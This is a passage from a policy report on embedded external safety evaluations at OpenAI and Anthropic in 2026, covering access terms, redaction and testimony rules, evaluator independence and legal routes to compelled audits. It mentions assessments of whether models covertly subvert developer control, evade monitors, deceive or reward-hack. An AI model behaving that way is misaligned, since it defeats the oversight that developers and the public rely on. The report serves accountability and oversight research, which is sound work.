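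The deepest access to OpenAI's code came with some of the tightest limits on publication. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the monitoring pilot, while the public got a summary. A company has good reason to keep descriptions of its weak points from attackers, but much less reason to stop evaluators from saying that they removed something. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

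Publication rights did not improve steadily either. In May 2026, the companies could comment on METR's report but not edit it. In September, METR reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

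OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls all four "embedded assessors", but their work differs a good deal.

| Assessor | Subject | Duration | Access to staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, six people | Staff chosen by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports, which OpenAI can redact |
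| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Not listed among its main forms of access | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Findings, but no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI |

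Apollo's assessment has the clearest terms. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Because Apollo stated the claims in advance, readers can later check whether it assessed all four.

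UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says Apollo's access includes relevant code and data, training run results, and versions of models from partway through training. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unfavourable. Intellectual property is a broad category at an AI company. OpenAI can also redact the evidence behind a conclusion, so readers might have to take Apollo's word for it.

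Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is an improvement on the summer's monitoring pilot. Apollo can tell readers which questions it could not assess and how redactions affected its conclusions, even when it cannot reveal what OpenAI removed.

The rule on employee testimony is stricter. According to the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

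Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week. If Apollo has the monitor's logs and they show the gap, it can publish the finding, subject to redactions. If the logs fall outside the agreed period, Apollo can publish only if OpenAI attests to the gap. This rule protects OpenAI from mistakes and gossip, and assessors should look for a second source anyway. But the rule is most restrictive when no record exists, which is when testimony is most valuable.

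A refusal to attest is hard to interpret because OpenAI would also refuse if the engineer were wrong. Suppose Apollo thinks there is an 80% chance that the engineer is right, or odds of 4 to 1. If OpenAI would always decline to attest to a false claim and would decline half the time when a claim is true, its refusal should lower Apollo's estimate to 67%, or odds of 2 to 1. OpenAI's response would be more informative if the company had to either confirm the claim or formally deny it, because a false denial could later be exposed.

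Employees with concerns may be unable to reach Apollo privately. If someone OpenAI has not approved contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Contact with outside evaluators was part of the dispute over the October dismissals, so staff could reasonably see this rule as a risk to their jobs.

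METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run it is studying. It can examine versions of the model, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring data. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on another assessment of monitoring but have not settled its scope.

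*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's plan to examine how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. This is closer to checking the company's own work than Goodfire's arrangement, which looks more like contract research because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in training. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but it gives outsiders less evidence about OpenAI's safety conduct.

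### Altman's pledge of employee-like access

In September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his own company to embedded evaluators the same day. Critics argue that the November agreements fall far short of Altman's promise.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Without Slack, an assessor has to know what to ask for, whereas an employee can search old conversations or ask a colleague in another team what happened.

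Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed safety researchers, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. Both men are in dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point about access.

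OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, wrote that the assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use.

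The access to models looks deep, and the lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but that lack doesn't explain why OpenAI needs to choose whom assessors interview. Security is a better explanation, since AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. But OpenAI's protocols already provide for a secure on-site environment and cooling-off periods, which address that risk without restricting conversations with staff.

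"Employee-like" is also vague, since a new recruit and a research director see very different things. But on any ordinary reading, an employee can talk to colleagues without getting the company's permission each time. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it is fairer to record the pledge as not yet met than as broken.

The choice of subjects is an even bigger limitation for anyone checking a company's promises. thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo's work on internal use will test some of OpenAI's safety claims, and Transluce's planned follow-up includes information on how test results affect release decisions. But nobody is assigned to compare the Preparedness Framework, clause by clause, with what staff did.

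### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, six days after Amodei's pledge. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, which would let evaluators watch training, follow decisions, speak directly to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. That is closer to full verification than anything in OpenAI's November agreements. But this was a plan, and Anthropic acknowledged that many details were unsettled, including what evaluators should see and how they should report it.

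Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it said in its announcement that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, an AFP report in The Straits Times.

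On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, a frontier developer should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.

Accenture appears to fail the test on commercial business. It already runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. A damaging report on Anthropic could therefore hurt sales that Accenture shares in. There is no public sign that Accenture's fee depends on its findings, and losing a client would hurt a large consultancy less than a small nonprofit. But readers cannot tell whether a mild report reflects Anthropic's good conduct or Accenture's interest in protecting the partnership.

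Accenture does have the advantage of size. Few organisations can do this work, and METR was involved in most of the engagements described here. The three Hugging Face investigators spent at most 18 working days on site between them. Apollo's six people could spend about 500 in four months. A developer with thousands of staff and many models in training would need several teams the size of Apollo's.

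Nonprofits face doubts about their independence too. David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, is among those who doubt that METR is independent, since it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it has discussed joining Anthropic's embedded evaluation at its own expense. Personal ties can still influence judgement, so an evaluator should publish its staff's past employers and financial interests as well as its donors.

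Using two unrelated evaluators would help. If Accenture and METR examined the same records separately, each would have a reason not to overlook something the other might report.

### What fuller access would include

In October 2026, METR made a more ambitious proposal, quoted in Mother Jones, that outside experts should ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have." This would include the company's training code and the simulation tools it uses to test agents. To investigate an incident, METR wants to read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

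Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around a developer's safety claims, which the evaluator then tries to verify or falsify. It adds that evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when making decisions. An assessor should therefore ask to see any bad results and how the company responded to them.

Internal auditors in other industries need much of the same material. Gomez and colleagues sort it into structural, procedural, operational and technical information. The table applies their categories to the claim that a company tested a model before giving it to staff.

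| Kind of information | What the assessor would ask for | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The safety policy and the list of people who can approve internal use | Who had to agree |
| Procedural | The test plan and the signed approval | What the company meant to do, and when it decided |
| Operational | Interviews with testers, incident records, internal test results | What staff did, and whether anyone objected |
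| Technical | Access logs, original test outputs, monitoring data | When use began, and whether the reported results are accurate |

The November agreements concentrate on technical information. An assessor with only this information might learn that a model failed a test but not that an executive had overruled the safety team. The signed approval alone would also be insufficient, since it might not show that the test was too easy.

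Gomez and colleagues rate audits of governance as low in cost and slower to lose their value than audits of models, because committees and decision rights change less often than models do. They rate model audits as costly, disruptive to releases and quickly out of date. A developer that finds frequent model testing too burdensome could still let an outsider read the minutes of its safety committee.

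Fuller access increases the risk of leaks. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving different people different levels of access, limiting how long access lasts, and using a secure "clean room" from which nobody can remove material. They also consider having the company employ auditors who report to its board. These internal auditors can see sensitive material with less risk of exposure, but the company pays them and they usually don't report to the public. They could still preserve and organise the records that an outside evaluator would later check.

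Researchers on frontier AI auditing have proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. Most engagements so far have been short and covered one model, incident or set of tests, so they are much closer to the bottom of the scale. Accurately labeling each audit with its level would discourage companies from presenting a six-week pilot as a complete audit.

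### What the law can compel

Almost all of this access depends on the company's consent. A company can refuse a request, end a pilot or offer narrower terms next time, and usually risks only bad publicity. The law provides a few exceptions.

| Route | Does it compel access? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, to general-purpose models and documents about them | Uncertain reach over models used only internally |
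| Illinois audits | An audit becomes compulsory from 2028 | Depends on the auditor's independence and access to records |
| California's auditor law | Not by itself; rules for auditors do not oblige a developer to hire one | Needs a separate duty to be audited |
| Subpoenas and court discovery | Yes | Slow, limited to the dispute, and often secret |
| White House accord | No | Companies can ignore it without legal penalty |
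| Embedded evaluation agreements | Only as far as the company agreed | The company decides whether to sign again |

The EU has the most direct power. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse.

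The Commission chooses the questions, so the company cannot limit the inquiry to a convenient topic. But the act's provisions on evaluating models cover models and documents and do not mention private interviews with staff. Confidentiality rules may also keep much of what officials find from the public. Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also promise to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find a qualified one.

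Illinois will require audits from 2028, so companies will no longer be able to refuse every auditor. The value of these audits will depend on who selects and pays the auditor, which records the auditor can demand, and how much of the report the public sees. If a developer can hire a business partner as its auditor and publish only a summary, a compulsory audit could be weaker than a voluntary one by an independent group.

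California's auditor law sets standards for auditors, which can make an assessment more credible but do not give anyone access to the records of a company that is not required to be audited. SB 53 does not require outside review either, since a developer can truthfully report that no outsiders took part in its risk assessments. For now, the state's strongest means of seeing OpenAI's records is its lawsuit, which covers only that company.

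The White House accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and other large AI companies signed it in late September 2026 and committed to independent external auditors. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is plausible, since four outside groups will assess some of its controls. But the agreements also show how easily a company can satisfy a general promise of outside assessment with terms it has largely chosen itself.

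A company could make its pledge more binding without waiting for a new law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so OpenAI or Anthropic could write embedded evaluation into the framework it publishes under the act. If the clause set a starting date and gave evaluators access to named types of records, private interviews and the right to disclose redactions, California could penalise the company for failing to provide them. The penalty would be small for either company, and either could later remove the clause, but it would have to publish and explain the change.
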